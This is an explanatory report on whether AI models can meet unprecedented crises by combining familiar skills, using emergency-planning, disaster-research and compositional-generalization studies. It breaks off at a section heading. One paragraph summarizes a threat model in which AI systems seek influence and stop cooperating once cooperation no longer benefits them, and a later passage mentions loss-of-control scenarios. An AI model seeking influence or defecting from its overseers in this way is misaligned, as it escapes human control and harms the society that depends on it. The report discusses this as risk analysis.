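# Can AI models meet unprecedented crises by combining familiar skills?

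## What would it mean to meet an unprecedented crisis with familiar skills?

AI models learn from examples, and no set of examples contains every war, epidemic or disaster that could happen. A model might still handle a new crisis through compositional generalization, which means solving a task that did not appear in training by combining parts that did. For example, a model that can plan transport, estimate how a disease spreads and bargain with a reluctant official might combine those skills to cope with a disaster unlike any on record. But much of the damage in a disaster comes from how its parts interact, and a model may not learn those interactions by studying the parts one at a time.

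Suppose a river is about to flood a coastal city, and the authorities have two days to move people out. A new contagious disease is already spreading there, and the port that brings in most of the city's food and medicine has closed. Much of the work calls for familiar skills. The authorities need logistics to count buses, find roads that will stay above water and bring supplies in overland. They need epidemiology to estimate how many people carry the disease and how fast they pass it on. And they need negotiation to persuade neighboring towns to take in evacuees whom they fear. A language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text) has probably been trained on a great deal of material about all three.

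The model has probably not encountered the three emergencies together, and each one affects the others. A standard evacuation plan fills every bus and shelter, which spreads infection. People can't follow a standard epidemic plan and stay at home, because their homes will be under water. The neighboring towns want to know how many evacuees are sick before they agree to anything, but the test kits needed to find out are still in containers at the port. In each of these interactions, the effect of one factor depends on the state of another, so a planner can't work out the effects separately and add them up. How badly separate plans go wrong depends on how strong the interactions are.

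### Why training cannot contain every crisis

Direct coverage, meaning training data that contains each kind of crisis or close examples of it, cannot work as a general policy because there are too many possible combinations. Suppose twenty factors can make an emergency worse (a flood, an epidemic, a closed port, a power failure and so on), and each is either present or absent. There are 190 possible pairs of factors, 1,140 possible triples, and 2^20, or 1,048,576, complete combinations. If each factor has three levels (absent, mild, severe), the total rises to about 3.5 billion, without counting the different orders in which the factors could occur.

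Few large crises have occurred compared with the million combinations. Even a thousand well-documented disasters, no two alike, would cover only about a tenth of one percent of them.

The problem is smaller than the count suggests, though. Many of the million combinations are nearly the same in practice, since a closed port changes little about an earthquake far inland. A single disaster with six of the twenty factors also contains 15 pairs and 20 triples. In principle, a little over a dozen such disasters could include every pair, while including every triple would take at least 57. Real history is much less efficient, because floods and power failures often occur together while other pairs rarely do. Still, a historical record could plausibly contain most of the pairs and almost none of the complete combinations. Whether that is enough depends on whether a model that has learned the small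 combinations can work out the large ones.

Simulating the missing cases would not help much either, because the outcomes would depend on the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulator. A million simulated disasters would not be a large data set by current standards, but any interaction the programmers left out would be missing from all of them.

### The argument for substitution, and the premise its critics deny

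If a model can't be trained directly on an unprecedented crisis, perhaps it can use familiar skills instead. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models have to combine familiar skills in new ways because training data is limited while real problems are open-ended. They study small puzzles with exactly checkable answers, not disasters. Applying their argument to a crisis requires four premises.

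1. The crisis divides into parts.
2. The model has learned each part.
3. The model can select the parts it needs and combine them.
4. The combination loses nothing that matters.

If all four hold, the model can respond well to a crisis although it never trained on one like it.

A skill here is a reusable ability that serves as a step in many tasks. An atomic task requires one use of one skill, while a composed task requires several uses whose results feed into one another. He and colleagues represent a composed task as a diagram in which each point is one use of a skill and each arrow runs from a step to a later one that depends on its result. The diagram for the flood is fairly tangled. The river forecast determines which roads are usable, and the roads determine the bus plan. The infection estimate feeds both the shelter plan and the talks with the neighboring towns. Deciding which family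 goes where depends on all of these results.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) observe in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that many real problems divide naturally into smaller ones. Others may not, and a crisis may not divide along the same lines as a government's work, such as between health and transport ministries. Premise 2 is demanding because the model must have learned each part over the range that the crisis requires. A river model trained only on ordinary floods has not learned how floods behave in general. Premise 3 is a claim about the model, so researchers can test it. He and colleagues report that training on single skills does not reliably carry over to tasks that combine them.

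The opposing claim is that premise 4 is false because in some crises, perhaps the worst ones, the right response depends on interactions that no separately learned skill covers. If so, a model could satisfy the other three premises and still produce a bad plan. This objection doesn't depend on how intelligent models are, since it would also apply to three excellent human specialists who had each read only their own literature and simply put their three plans together.

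This is different from a failure of premise 3, where the model fails to use knowledge that was in its training text. For example, a model might assign people to gymnasiums without accounting for disease, even though its training text included accounts of disease spreading in crowded shelters. More practice on composed tasks might fix that, but it won't teach the model about a joint effect that appears in no text or data set.

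A defender of substitution can reasonably reply that some interactions follow from the parts. Diseases spread through contact, and shelters increase contact. A model that has learned why epidemics grow, and not just what their curves look like, could work out the danger of a crowded shelter without having seen an example. The question then depends on how many of the interactions in a real crisis can be derived this way and how many somebody has to observe first, which no general argument settles.

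### Four ways a crisis can be new

A crisis can be unprecedented in several ways, and evidence about one kind of novelty can be of very little use in judging another. The four kinds below are this report's own classification, not an established one.

- A new combination brings together parts that are each familiar. The city has handled floods, epidemics and port closures before, but never all three in the same week.
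- A new magnitude takes a familiar part outside its recorded range: the river rises two meters above the highest mark anyone has measured. Pumps and levees that coped with every earlier flood may give way together.
- A new part is something with no record at all, such as a pathogen that no laboratory has described. General epidemiology still applies, but the model has no facts about how this disease spreads or whom it kills.
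- A new interaction is a joint effect that nobody has seen. Say the floodwater carries an industrial chemical that toxicologists know well, and exposure to it turns a mild, well-studied infection into a deadly one. Both parts are in the textbooks, and the deaths come from the connection between them.

A new combination mostly tests premise 3, the ability to select and combine. New magnitudes and new parts cast doubt on premise 2, since the model may not have learned what it needs. New interactions cast doubt on premise 4. Real emergencies mix these four kinds of novelty, and the flooded city could easily have all of them. But a model that recombines familiar tasks well has not shown that it can forecast a river at a height no gauge has recorded.

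### Where the idea of compositional generalization comes from

Zhang and colleagues define compositional generalization as "the ability to solve unseen problems by composing familiar ones." The dispute over whether neural networks can do this is much older than language models. Discussions of it usually start with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the networks of their day as models of the human mind. Like current networks, those consisted of simple units with adjustable connections and learned from the statistics of their training examples.

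Their main evidence was a property they called systematicity. Nobody who speaks English can understand "John loves the girl" and yet fail to understand "the girl loves John." Compare a traveler who has memorized a phrase book, and who can learn any one phrase without learning the rest. Speakers are not like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so that the ability to think one brings with it the ability to think the other. They extended the point to animals. It would be very odd, they thought, to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. The networks they had in mind gave the parts no such role, so nothing in their design ruled out gaps of this sort. (They did allow that a network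 might serve as the hardware on which a symbol-using mind runs.)

Their argument also needs a condition similar to premise 4, that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence in which it occurs. Idioms break this condition. Someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" can't work out from them that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Critics of substitution think that familiar actions in a crisis are often like idioms, because their effects change with the situation. Moving people to shelters is sound advice in a flood, but it can spread disease if the people are infectious.

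Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected, however, that people overestimate how often meaning really shifts with context. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed, but "good" may have a single meaning with a blank in it, which the listener fills with whatever we want from books or from rests. A defender of substitution can argue the same way. Perhaps a well-learned evacuation skill has a blank for whatever makes it dangerous to gather people together, and the epidemic fills it in. That would save premise 4, provided that the model learned the skill with that blank during training. A model that learned evacuation only from floods among healthy people might not have.

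Researchers still disagree about how well neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points to early replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn, including Paul Smolensky's 1990 demonstration that a network's numerical representations can hold symbolic structures without loss. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favorable. It credits networks with growing compositional ability, especially when their training gives them practice at it, but lists statistically rare combinations among their remaining weaknesses. That weakness matters here because an unprecedented crisis is an extremely rare combination.

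Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) separates generalization, which is how well a system behaves in new situations, from systematicity in the 1988 sense. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) restates systematicity as an entailment between abilities, so that whoever has one necessarily has the other. An emergency manager might reasonably care only about behavior, but nobody can test a model on an unprecedented crisis beforehand. If the entailment held, good results on ordinary emergencies would show that the model could handle the same parts in a new arrangement. Without it, those results are only evidence, and its strength depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

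A case is out-of-distribution when it differs from the data a model learned from in a way that could affect the model's answers. Every flood has different street names, but that alone would not make it out-of-distribution. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on automated vehicles, traces such cases to the limited conditions in which engineers collect their data. The term is less precise for language models. Zhang and colleagues use "in-distribution" loosely, for prompts to which a model can reasonably respond, and on that usage it is close to a tautology to say that models do badly out of distribution. To predict a failure, one has to say beforehand what is new about the case, such as the magnitude or the interaction. Zhang and colleagues also call a task locally in-distribution when each step looks familiar to the model performing it, even though the task as a whole is new.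 In the flooded city, every step might look familiar while the danger lies in a connection that no step includes.

### Why the question matters for AI risk

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines a society that depends on automated systems, and he expects that an unrecoverable catastrophe would most likely begin in a period of "heightened vulnerability" such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failures make the shock bigger, which pushes other systems further from the conditions of their training until they fail too, as do many frightened people. Christiano's systems also seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits them. That is a problem with their aims, related to goal misgeneralization,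 where a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. But a cascade could also happen without bad aims, if many systems had the same gap in what they learned. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that layering AI safety techniques helps only to the extent that the layers don't fail together. If the evacuation planner, the hospital scheduler and the customs office all run on copies of one model, an interaction that one of them hasn't learned is missing from all three, so they could all fail at once.

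## Can emergency planners prepare functions instead of scenarios?

Emergency planners face too many possible crises to write a plan for each kind, so they usually rely on all-hazards planning. A city prepares the functions that most emergencies require, such as warning, moving and sheltering people, treating the injured and deciding who is in command. According to an article in the trade magazine Government Technology, many emergency managers mistakenly think the name means a plan for every eventuality, which no organization could afford even if it could foresee them all.

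Emergency planners who prepare functions instead of scenarios are betting that functions prepared one at a time, and practiced mostly in ordinary emergencies, will still work together in an emergency unlike any before. The argument for substitution rests on much the same assumption. Planners have worked this way for more than forty years, so there is a record to examine.

### How planners build a plan out of functions

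The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters, explains the method in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for state and local planners. Planners look for tasks that recur across the hazards their community faces. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills differ in speed and extent, but any of them can force a city to order an evacuation and open shelters. FEMA holds that the general tasks involved are the same each time, so planners describe each common task once and name the organization responsible for it.

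In the most common format, a base plan describes the community's overall emergency organization. Functional annexes each cover one job, such as communications or damage assessment, and the people, equipment and legal powers it needs. Hazard-specific annexes contain only what is different about a particular hazard, and FEMA tells planners not to repeat material from the functional annexes in them.

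FEMA gives an example of such a difference. The functional annex on mutual aid may describe how a city borrows resources from its neighbors. In the pandemic annex, planners may have to add that the neighbors could need all their resources themselves. This is an interaction in the sense introduced earlier, because the value of asking for help depends on whether the hazard has also reached the neighbors. A hazard annex, then, is partly a list of the interactions that planners already know about.

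The guide describes 19 hazard-specific annexes, from drought to radiological incidents, and leaves room for more. Nineteen hazards make 171 pairs, too many for planners to write an annex for each. The flooded city could have a good flood annex and a good pandemic annex but no guidance on how to shelter infectious evacuees. To handle such gaps, FEMA advises planners to keep plans flexible, test them in exercises of varying type and size, and not treat them as scripts to follow to the letter. The method therefore relies on people who can adjust the functions during a crisis as well as on the functions themselves.

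### Why different disasters create similar work

Much of the case for all-hazards planning comes from sociologists who went to disaster sites and watched what people did. In *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) drew on seven years of studies by the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University, covering more than 100 community disasters. They observed that many of the problems in a disaster come from the community's own response rather than from the flood or fire itself.

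Disaster researchers distinguish between two kinds of demand. Agent-generated demands come from the hazard and include warning the people in its path, searching for the missing and treating the injured. Response-generated demands come from the response itself and include communications, supplies and coordination among everyone who turns up. Coordination can be an enormous task. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Quarantelli cites a fire at a single Canadian plant that brought 348 organizations to the site, including 31 fire departments and at least 52 private-sector participants. Almost any large emergency would draw a similar crowd, whether it began with a fire or an earthquake.

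If response-generated demands, such as coordination, depend little on the hazard, a city can prepare for them without knowing which hazard is coming. This is the best argument for preparing functions instead of scenarios, and it also supports the idea that a model could reuse its skills. But the argument doesn't cover demands specific to the hazard. Even a model that coordinates 348 organizations well still needs information about the hazard itself, such as what is burning.

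Dynes and colleagues also advised planners to prepare for what is likely. They wrote that anyone can dream up catastrophes that defy planning, such as one that causes 10,000 casualties in a single community. By their account, the worst American disaster, the Galveston hurricane of 1900, had killed about 5,000 people, and major disasters in recent years had killed about 200 a year in total. This was sensible advice for a town with a small budget, but it means that planners developed the method for ordinary disasters.

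### When the same event hits the helpers

Quarantelli himself later argued that the largest events differ in kind from ordinary disasters. He distinguished the two in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), and in the SSRC essay he described Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, as almost a textbook catastrophe.

Most of his differences concern who is left to help. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a major disaster, but it destroyed less than two percent of the city's housing, so people who lost their homes could stay with friends and relatives nearby. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, so people had nowhere nearby to go. Catastrophes also tend to wreck police stations and clinics and leave local officials dead, injured or out of contact. Neighboring towns cannot send help when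 the same storm has hit them. After Katrina, the small cities of southern Mississippi could not turn to New Orleans, the nearest big city, because 80 percent of it was under water. In a catastrophe, nearly all the ordinary functions of a community stop at once, partly because failures of power, water and transport are connected.

A planner can't work out the effects of a catastrophe by scaling up those of a disaster. Suppose a storm leaves a city needing 100 ambulances. The city has enough, because it owns 60 and can borrow another 60. A storm twice as bad might raise the need to 200, and a planner who assumes that only the need changes will expect to be 80 short. But if that storm also floods half of the city's ambulances and all of its neighbors', the city has 30 left and is 170 short. The change in magnitude has created a new interaction, because the amount of help available now depends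 on the size of the storm.

Quarantelli did not conclude that planners should abandon the functions. Individuals behave much the same in catastrophes as in disasters. They seldom panic, families mostly evacuate together, and neighbors help one another. The differences are larger for organizations and governments, where information gets worse and coordination harder. He thought that people respond best when planners ask them to do things close to their everyday routines, and that this probably holds for catastrophes too, but that catastrophes require far more improvisation. He wrote soon after Katrina, before systematic studies existed, and some of his evidence was thin. For instance, he acknowledged that the claim that only about two-thirds of New Orleans police officers reported for duty and stayed rested on anecdotes.

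### What the COVID-19 pandemic tested

A pandemic seems like a hard case for a method developed from hurricanes and fires, because a virus doesn't destroy buildings and spreads across a whole country. In *A disaster by any other name?*, Penta, Kendra and colleagues (2021) used six propositions to compare the management problems of COVID-19 with those that decades of research had found in other disasters. One was that officials manage pandemics like other disasters, and another was that responders face the same trouble with floods of information, donations and volunteers. The others covered improvisation, public behavior, medical care and the harm that a response can itself cause.

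Penta and colleagues relied mainly on news reports, chiefly from *The New York Times*. They also ran a keyword search of more than 7,000 documents, many of them from government agencies. They judged that all six propositions held up. Hospitals that needed masks had to turn away unsuitable donations, as towns do after hurricanes. Nurses volunteered in large numbers, and processing them caused delays. The researchers concluded that all-hazards planning remains valid and that the pandemic had quickly become a crisis of production and logistics.

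Penta and colleagues argue for relying on the systems that people use most often, even for an unusual hazard, because a specialized plan gets so little use that nobody finds its faults. The US government's pandemic plans made the health department the lead agency. But when officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, participants remained unsure whether the health department or FEMA was in charge. When the real pandemic came, the health department led at first, and in late March 2020 the government put FEMA in charge.

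However, the study was not a demanding test. Penta and colleagues chose topics that disaster researchers had already explored well, which made similarities easier to find than differences. Their search terms included "incident command system" and "supply chain," so they might have missed documents about wholly unfamiliar problems. They also counted widespread use of the Incident Command System, a standard way of dividing authority among responders, as evidence that the pandemic resembled other disasters. But its use doesn't show that it worked, and Quarantelli doubted its value even in ordinary disasters. Penta and colleagues wrote during the pandemic response, before agencies had reviewed their own performance, and did not compare places that planned by function with places that planned by hazard.

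They also say that all-hazards planning is for strategic work, such as finding out what hospitals need and who can supply it, and isn't meant to tell a doctor how to treat a patient on a ventilator. So the study supports the view that coordination skills carry over to a new hazard, but leaves open whether the skills being coordinated, such as treating patients, also carry over.

The UK's pandemic planning illustrates that second problem. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Citing the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) among other sources, the paper says the UK's preparations failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms, making the response ineffective. It is easy to see how this property of the virus could make a plan fail,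 though it probably can't explain everything that went wrong.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and that officials isolate everyone who falls ill, perfectly and at once. If *a* is the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, each case still leads to 3 × *a* new ones. When *a* is 10 percent, that is 0.3 and the outbreak dies away. When *a* is 40 percent, it is 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing, although the officials have carried out their function without a single mistake. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

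The plan therefore failed mainly because of a new part, a pathogen whose properties differed from those planners had expected. Isolating the sick is less effective when people without symptoms can spread the disease. But silent spread was not new to medicine. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, spread typhoid in the early twentieth century without being ill. Planners could have prepared for silent spread by asking what to do about any disease that spreads this way, instead of what to do about influenza. Mengesha and colleagues fairly treat the case as evidence against planning for one specific scenario. But general functions would not have solved the problem by themselves, because running shelters and supply lines well does not reveal that healthy-looking people are infectious.

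### Choosing capabilities from a list of scenarios

Capability-based planning uses scenarios to find out what a government needs, while trying not to rely on any single one. FEMA describes it as working from scenarios to tasks, and from tasks to the people, training and equipment needed to perform them. Planners can draw up a table with a row for each capability and a column for each scenario, then judge whether each capability would help in each scenario. A capability that helps in most scenarios is worth having even if nobody can say which one will happen.

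The weakness of ranking capabilities by how many scenarios they help in is that the ranking depends on which scenarios planners choose. The US government derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, and 12 of them concerned terrorism, which according to Mengesha and colleagues skewed the list toward those threats. A capability that helps only against terrorism would be useful in 80 percent of these scenarios, and one that helps only in the rest would be useful in 20 percent. If the planners had written five terrorism scenarios and ten others, the figures would have been about 33 and 67 percent, and the ranking would have reversed even though the actual threats were the same.

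Mengesha and colleagues propose a more systematic way of choosing scenarios for crises that AI causes or makes worse. They consider four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and planners look for a scenario to fit each combination. Raters then judge whether each capability addresses a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how much it would help and what side effects it would have.

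In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They say they hold the results lightly. Measures for mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, which fits the older finding that nearly every disaster requires coordination. All but one of the 13 capabilities appeared to need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so on these ratings a government that had prepared 11 might still fail.

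Choosing scenarios this way makes the bias visible but doesn't remove it. Mengesha and colleagues concede that a different team would have asked different questions and chosen different scenarios. If no scenario on the list includes a particular interaction, a capability that would handle it gets no credit in the table.

### What people do when the plan runs out

Kendra and his fellow disaster researcher Tricia Wachtendorf studied how New York City officials improvised after the attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed the city's emergency operations center, which the whole response plan depended on. Officials set up a replacement in a cruise ship terminal on the Hudson River, including a large mapping service from which responders could order the maps they needed. They restored the center's functions in a building meant for something else.

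Penta and colleagues found similar recombination during the pandemic. Clothing manufacturers switched to making masks, restaurants sold groceries from their own supply chains, and states let doctors from elsewhere practice within their borders. At least 13 American medical schools let students graduate early so they could help.

Several of these recombinations only partly worked. Clothing makers knew how to sew and hospitals knew how to use masks, but the fabric masks did not protect as well as the N95 masks that hospitals were short of. Licensing rules and difficulty finding places to work delayed some of the new medical graduates. In each case the people had the right skills, but the combination had a requirement that neither side would have encountered in its ordinary work. They could discover the problem within days because they were there when the combination failed.

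If very different hazards create similar work, an AI model that can coordinate supplies and write clear warnings can probably use those skills in a crisis it never saw in training. Practicing functions may also help models, since common functions offer many more examples to learn from than rare scenarios do. The division of labor is harder to transfer. All-hazards planners prepare the coordination and leave the medicine to doctors and the chemistry to chemists, whereas people often hope that one model will do all of it. In that case, no independent specialist would be there to object if the plan misunderstood a disease.

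People can also learn during the event. FEMA tells planners to replace the assumptions in their prepared plans with facts as an incident develops. When doctors had no clear guidance on treating COVID-19, some compared notes in Facebook groups. A language model's internal settings usually stay the same while people are using it, but it can still change its advice when it reads new reports. Someone has to make the observations in those reports. In the coastal city with the contaminated floodwater, the first to notice the danger may be a nurse who sees that patients from one district are dying of something that shouldn't kill them. The model will keep sending evacuation buses through the water until it receives her report and can revise the plan.

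## When do the parts of a crisis interact so that separate answers go wrong?

When the parts of a crisis interact, arithmetic shows how much error comes from answering them separately and when an adviser can safely ignore that error.

### Harm as a sum of separate and joint effects

Suppose each of two factors can be absent (0) or present (1), and let *H* be the number of deaths. Whatever the four possible death tolls are, one formula fits them:

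*H* = *c* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂

The constant *c* is the toll when both factors are absent, and each *a* is what one factor adds alone. The pair effect *b*₁₂ counts only when both factors are present, because otherwise at least one *x* is zero. It equals the toll with both factors, minus the toll with only the first, minus the toll with only the second, plus *c*. The factors interact if *b*₁₂ is not zero. It can be negative, as when a rainstorm floods a valley but also puts out the wildfire above it.

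A third factor adds two more pair effects and a triple effect, which is whatever remains after the single and pair effects. An adviser who knows only the constant and the single effects will be wrong by the sum of the joint effects among the factors present. With twenty factors, the formula has over a million terms, and this adviser knows 21 of them. The size of the missing terms matters more than their number, so the adviser will be nearly right if most of them are close to zero. Even a large error does no harm unless it changes which action looks best.

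### A flood and an epidemic

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten thousand people live where a river will rise. If they stay, 200 will drown, and if they move to shelters, none will. A disease is also spreading. It will infect 500 people (5 percent) if they stay at home and 4,000 (40 percent) if they move to crowded shelters. Moving therefore prevents 200 drownings and adds 3,500 infections.

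Let *f* be the share of infected people who die. Staying leads to 200 + 500*f* deaths and moving leads to 4,000*f*. The two are equal when 3,500*f* = 200, or *f* is about 5.7 percent. Staying is safer if *f* is higher than that.

| | Deaths if people stay | Deaths if people move |
|---|---|---|
| No epidemic | 200 | 0 |
| Epidemic that kills 1% of the infected | 205 | 40 |
| Epidemic that kills 10% of the infected | 250 | 400 |

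An action can also be a factor in the formula. The pair effect of moving and the epidemic is 3,500*f*, or 35 deaths in the second row and 350 in the third. Only the effect in the third row is large enough to reverse the decision.

Suppose two specialists work separately. The flood specialist compares 200 deaths with none and recommends moving everyone. The epidemiologist assumes that people are at home and forecasts 500 infections. A city that relies on both reports will move 10,000 people and expect 500 infections, but get 4,000. Neither specialist has made a mistake in their own subject, but only the flood specialist knows how many people will share a room in the shelters, and only the epidemiologist knows how crowding affects the spread of infection.

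One figure, the number of people per room, has to pass from the first to the second. The epidemiologist can then use an infection rate of 40 percent instead of 5 percent, and somebody has to compare the extra deaths from disease with the 200 drownings. Once they have found the interaction, they can also try to weaken it. If they use twice as many buildings and halve the infection rate in shelters to 20 percent, moving adds 1,500 infections and is still safer unless the disease kills more than about 13 percent of the infected.

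### A simulated hurricane during COVID-19

In *Compound Risks of Hurricane Evacuation Amid the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Pei, Dahl and colleagues (2020) studied a realistic version of this problem, a hypothetical Category 3 hurricane approaching southeast Florida in the summer of 2020. They estimated from studies of earlier storms that 48 percent of the people in four counties would leave home, 2.3 million of them for other counties. They spread these evacuees over 165 counties that people had chosen during Hurricane Irma in 2017. Then they ran a disease model of all 3,142 US counties with and without the evacuation.

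The evacuation added about 12,700 reported cases in four weeks if the destination counties kept transmission from rising, and about 61,500 if the newcomers raised transmission there by 20 percent. In the second scenario, 85 percent of the added cases were in the counties that took people in, so neighboring towns would have had reason to be reluctant.

The choice of destination also mattered less as crowding got worse. Sending most evacuees to counties where the disease was spreading slowly cut the added cases by half when transmission did not rise, but by only about 8 percent when it rose by a fifth. So an official who had learned "choose destinations with little transmission" as a separate rule would have greatly overestimated its benefit in crowded conditions.

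The effect was much weaker than in the invented flood, which adds 35 infections for every 100 people moved. The simulation's worst case added about 3 reported cases per 100 evacuees, though the true number would have been higher because many infections went unreported in 2020. Pei and colleagues stress that the purpose of evacuation is to save lives, but they did not estimate how many evacuees the storm would have killed had they stayed, so their results can't show whether evacuation was the wrong choice.

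The researchers combined a standard epidemic model with surveys of evacuees, so they could study how millions of people fleeing a hurricane would affect this pandemic without having observed such an evacuation. They used the model to estimate the effects of extra contact, but they assumed the increases of 10 and 20 percent rather than calculating them from the layout of hotels and shelters.

It was easy to foresee that a hurricane evacuation could spread COVID-19. *Mitigating the Twin Threats of Climate-Driven Atlantic Hurricanes and COVID-19 Transmission* lists long drives in shared cars, crowded rest stops and hotels among the ways this could happen. It also cites a small precedent from early 2020, when people from badly affected northeastern cities moved to second homes on the hurricane coast and set off clusters of cases there.

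### Why separate answers often work

Specialists would be of little use, even in ordinary times, if everything strongly affected everything else. Herbert Simon (1962) offered an explanation of why they are useful in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within subsystems but only weakly between them.

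His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

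Simon concluded that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process, because the details inside one room no longer affect the next.

By this account, separate answers are safe until the weak connections have had time to take effect. A hospital can ignore a closed port on the first day because it has medicine in stock. By the third week it can't, but it still needs to know only how much medicine will arrive, not which crane is broken. An adviser could therefore compare how long each connection takes to act with how long the plan lasts. In the flooded city, the water arrives within two days but an infection caught in a shelter takes longer to appear,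 so a plan made for the flood alone would look successful at first.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and society, although they are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He also saw that they might only seem common, because complex systems without such a structure could largely escape our observation and understanding. The systems we know well may therefore be the easy ones. He compared the boundaries between departments in an organization to the walls between rooms. A crisis can breach those boundaries. For example, health and transport ministries that normally have little to discuss about buses have a great deal to discuss when the buses carry infected people.

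### Failures that combine faster than people can respond

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems with few barriers between their parts. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory's two main terms. In a system with interactive complexity, small failures can combine in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps can't wait, their order is fixed and substitutes are scarce, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

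A system can have one of these properties without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so people can understand its failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can teach the class or postpone it. Perrow expected the worst kind of accidents in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants.

At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours in hadn't noticed what the others had missed.

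This is close to the case that critics of substitution have in mind, since the staff knew the parts and that was not enough. But interactive complexity depends partly on what people can foresee. It occurs when "no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action," according to *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A better-informed operator, human or AI, might foresee more. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety engineering, likewise calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about how well people can deal with complexity.

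Accidents of this kind also seem to be rare. The encyclopedia entry excludes the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because people made large, avoidable mistakes in both cases. It attributes most accidents to the failure of a component. This gives some support to substitution, although one would expect to find the exceptions in unprecedented crises.

Tight coupling is harder to dismiss as a lack of knowledge. If the specialists in the flooded city had two weeks to prepare, they could send a few hundred people to a shelter, count the infections and revise the plan, but they can't do this in two days because the last bus would leave before the first results arrived.

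### Hazards that arrive together

*A typology of compound climate and weather events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) defines a compound event as a combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk, and distinguishes four types.

- In a preconditioned event, an earlier state makes a later hazard worse. A warm spring brings out the leaves on maple trees, and a late frost then destroys them. The same frost would do less harm to bare branches.
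- In a multivariate event, several hazards or drivers act in one place at the same time, as when heavy rain swells a river while a storm pushes the sea up its mouth.
- In a temporally compounding event, hazards follow one another in the same place, such as a series of heavy rains that fill a lake.
- In a spatially compounding event, hazards in connected places add to a common harm. The climate pattern El Niño can cause maize harvests to fail on several continents at once.

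Some events fit more than one type, and *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, the journal article on the scheme, allows for "soft boundaries" between types. The flooded city would fit several types if the scheme also covered diseases and closed ports.

The types include two problems that an adviser should keep apart. The first is that hazards with a common cause coincide more often than chance would suggest. If a dangerous river flood and a dangerous storm surge each have a 1 percent chance in a given year and are independent, both will occur in about one year in 10,000. If the same storms cause both, it could be as often as one year in 100, and an adviser who overlooks this will be unprepared. The second is that hazards can do more damage together than separately. The flood and surge may do so because a high sea stops the river from draining, and an adviser who overlooks that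 will prepare the wrong response.

Brett, White and colleagues (2025) point out in *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* that joint effects aren't always worse. They found 366 papers on compound events from 2012 to 2022, most of them about Europe, Asia and North America, with large gaps for Africa, South America and Oceania. Compound-event research covers only weather and climate, so a flood during an epidemic belongs to the broader study of multiple hazards. Brett and colleagues say researchers in that field have made significant progress in measuring interactions only recently. Earlier work often overlaid maps of single hazards or described the links in words. This literature will therefore give a language model much more training data on which hazards can coincide than on how much worse they make each other.

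### Two networks that depend on each other

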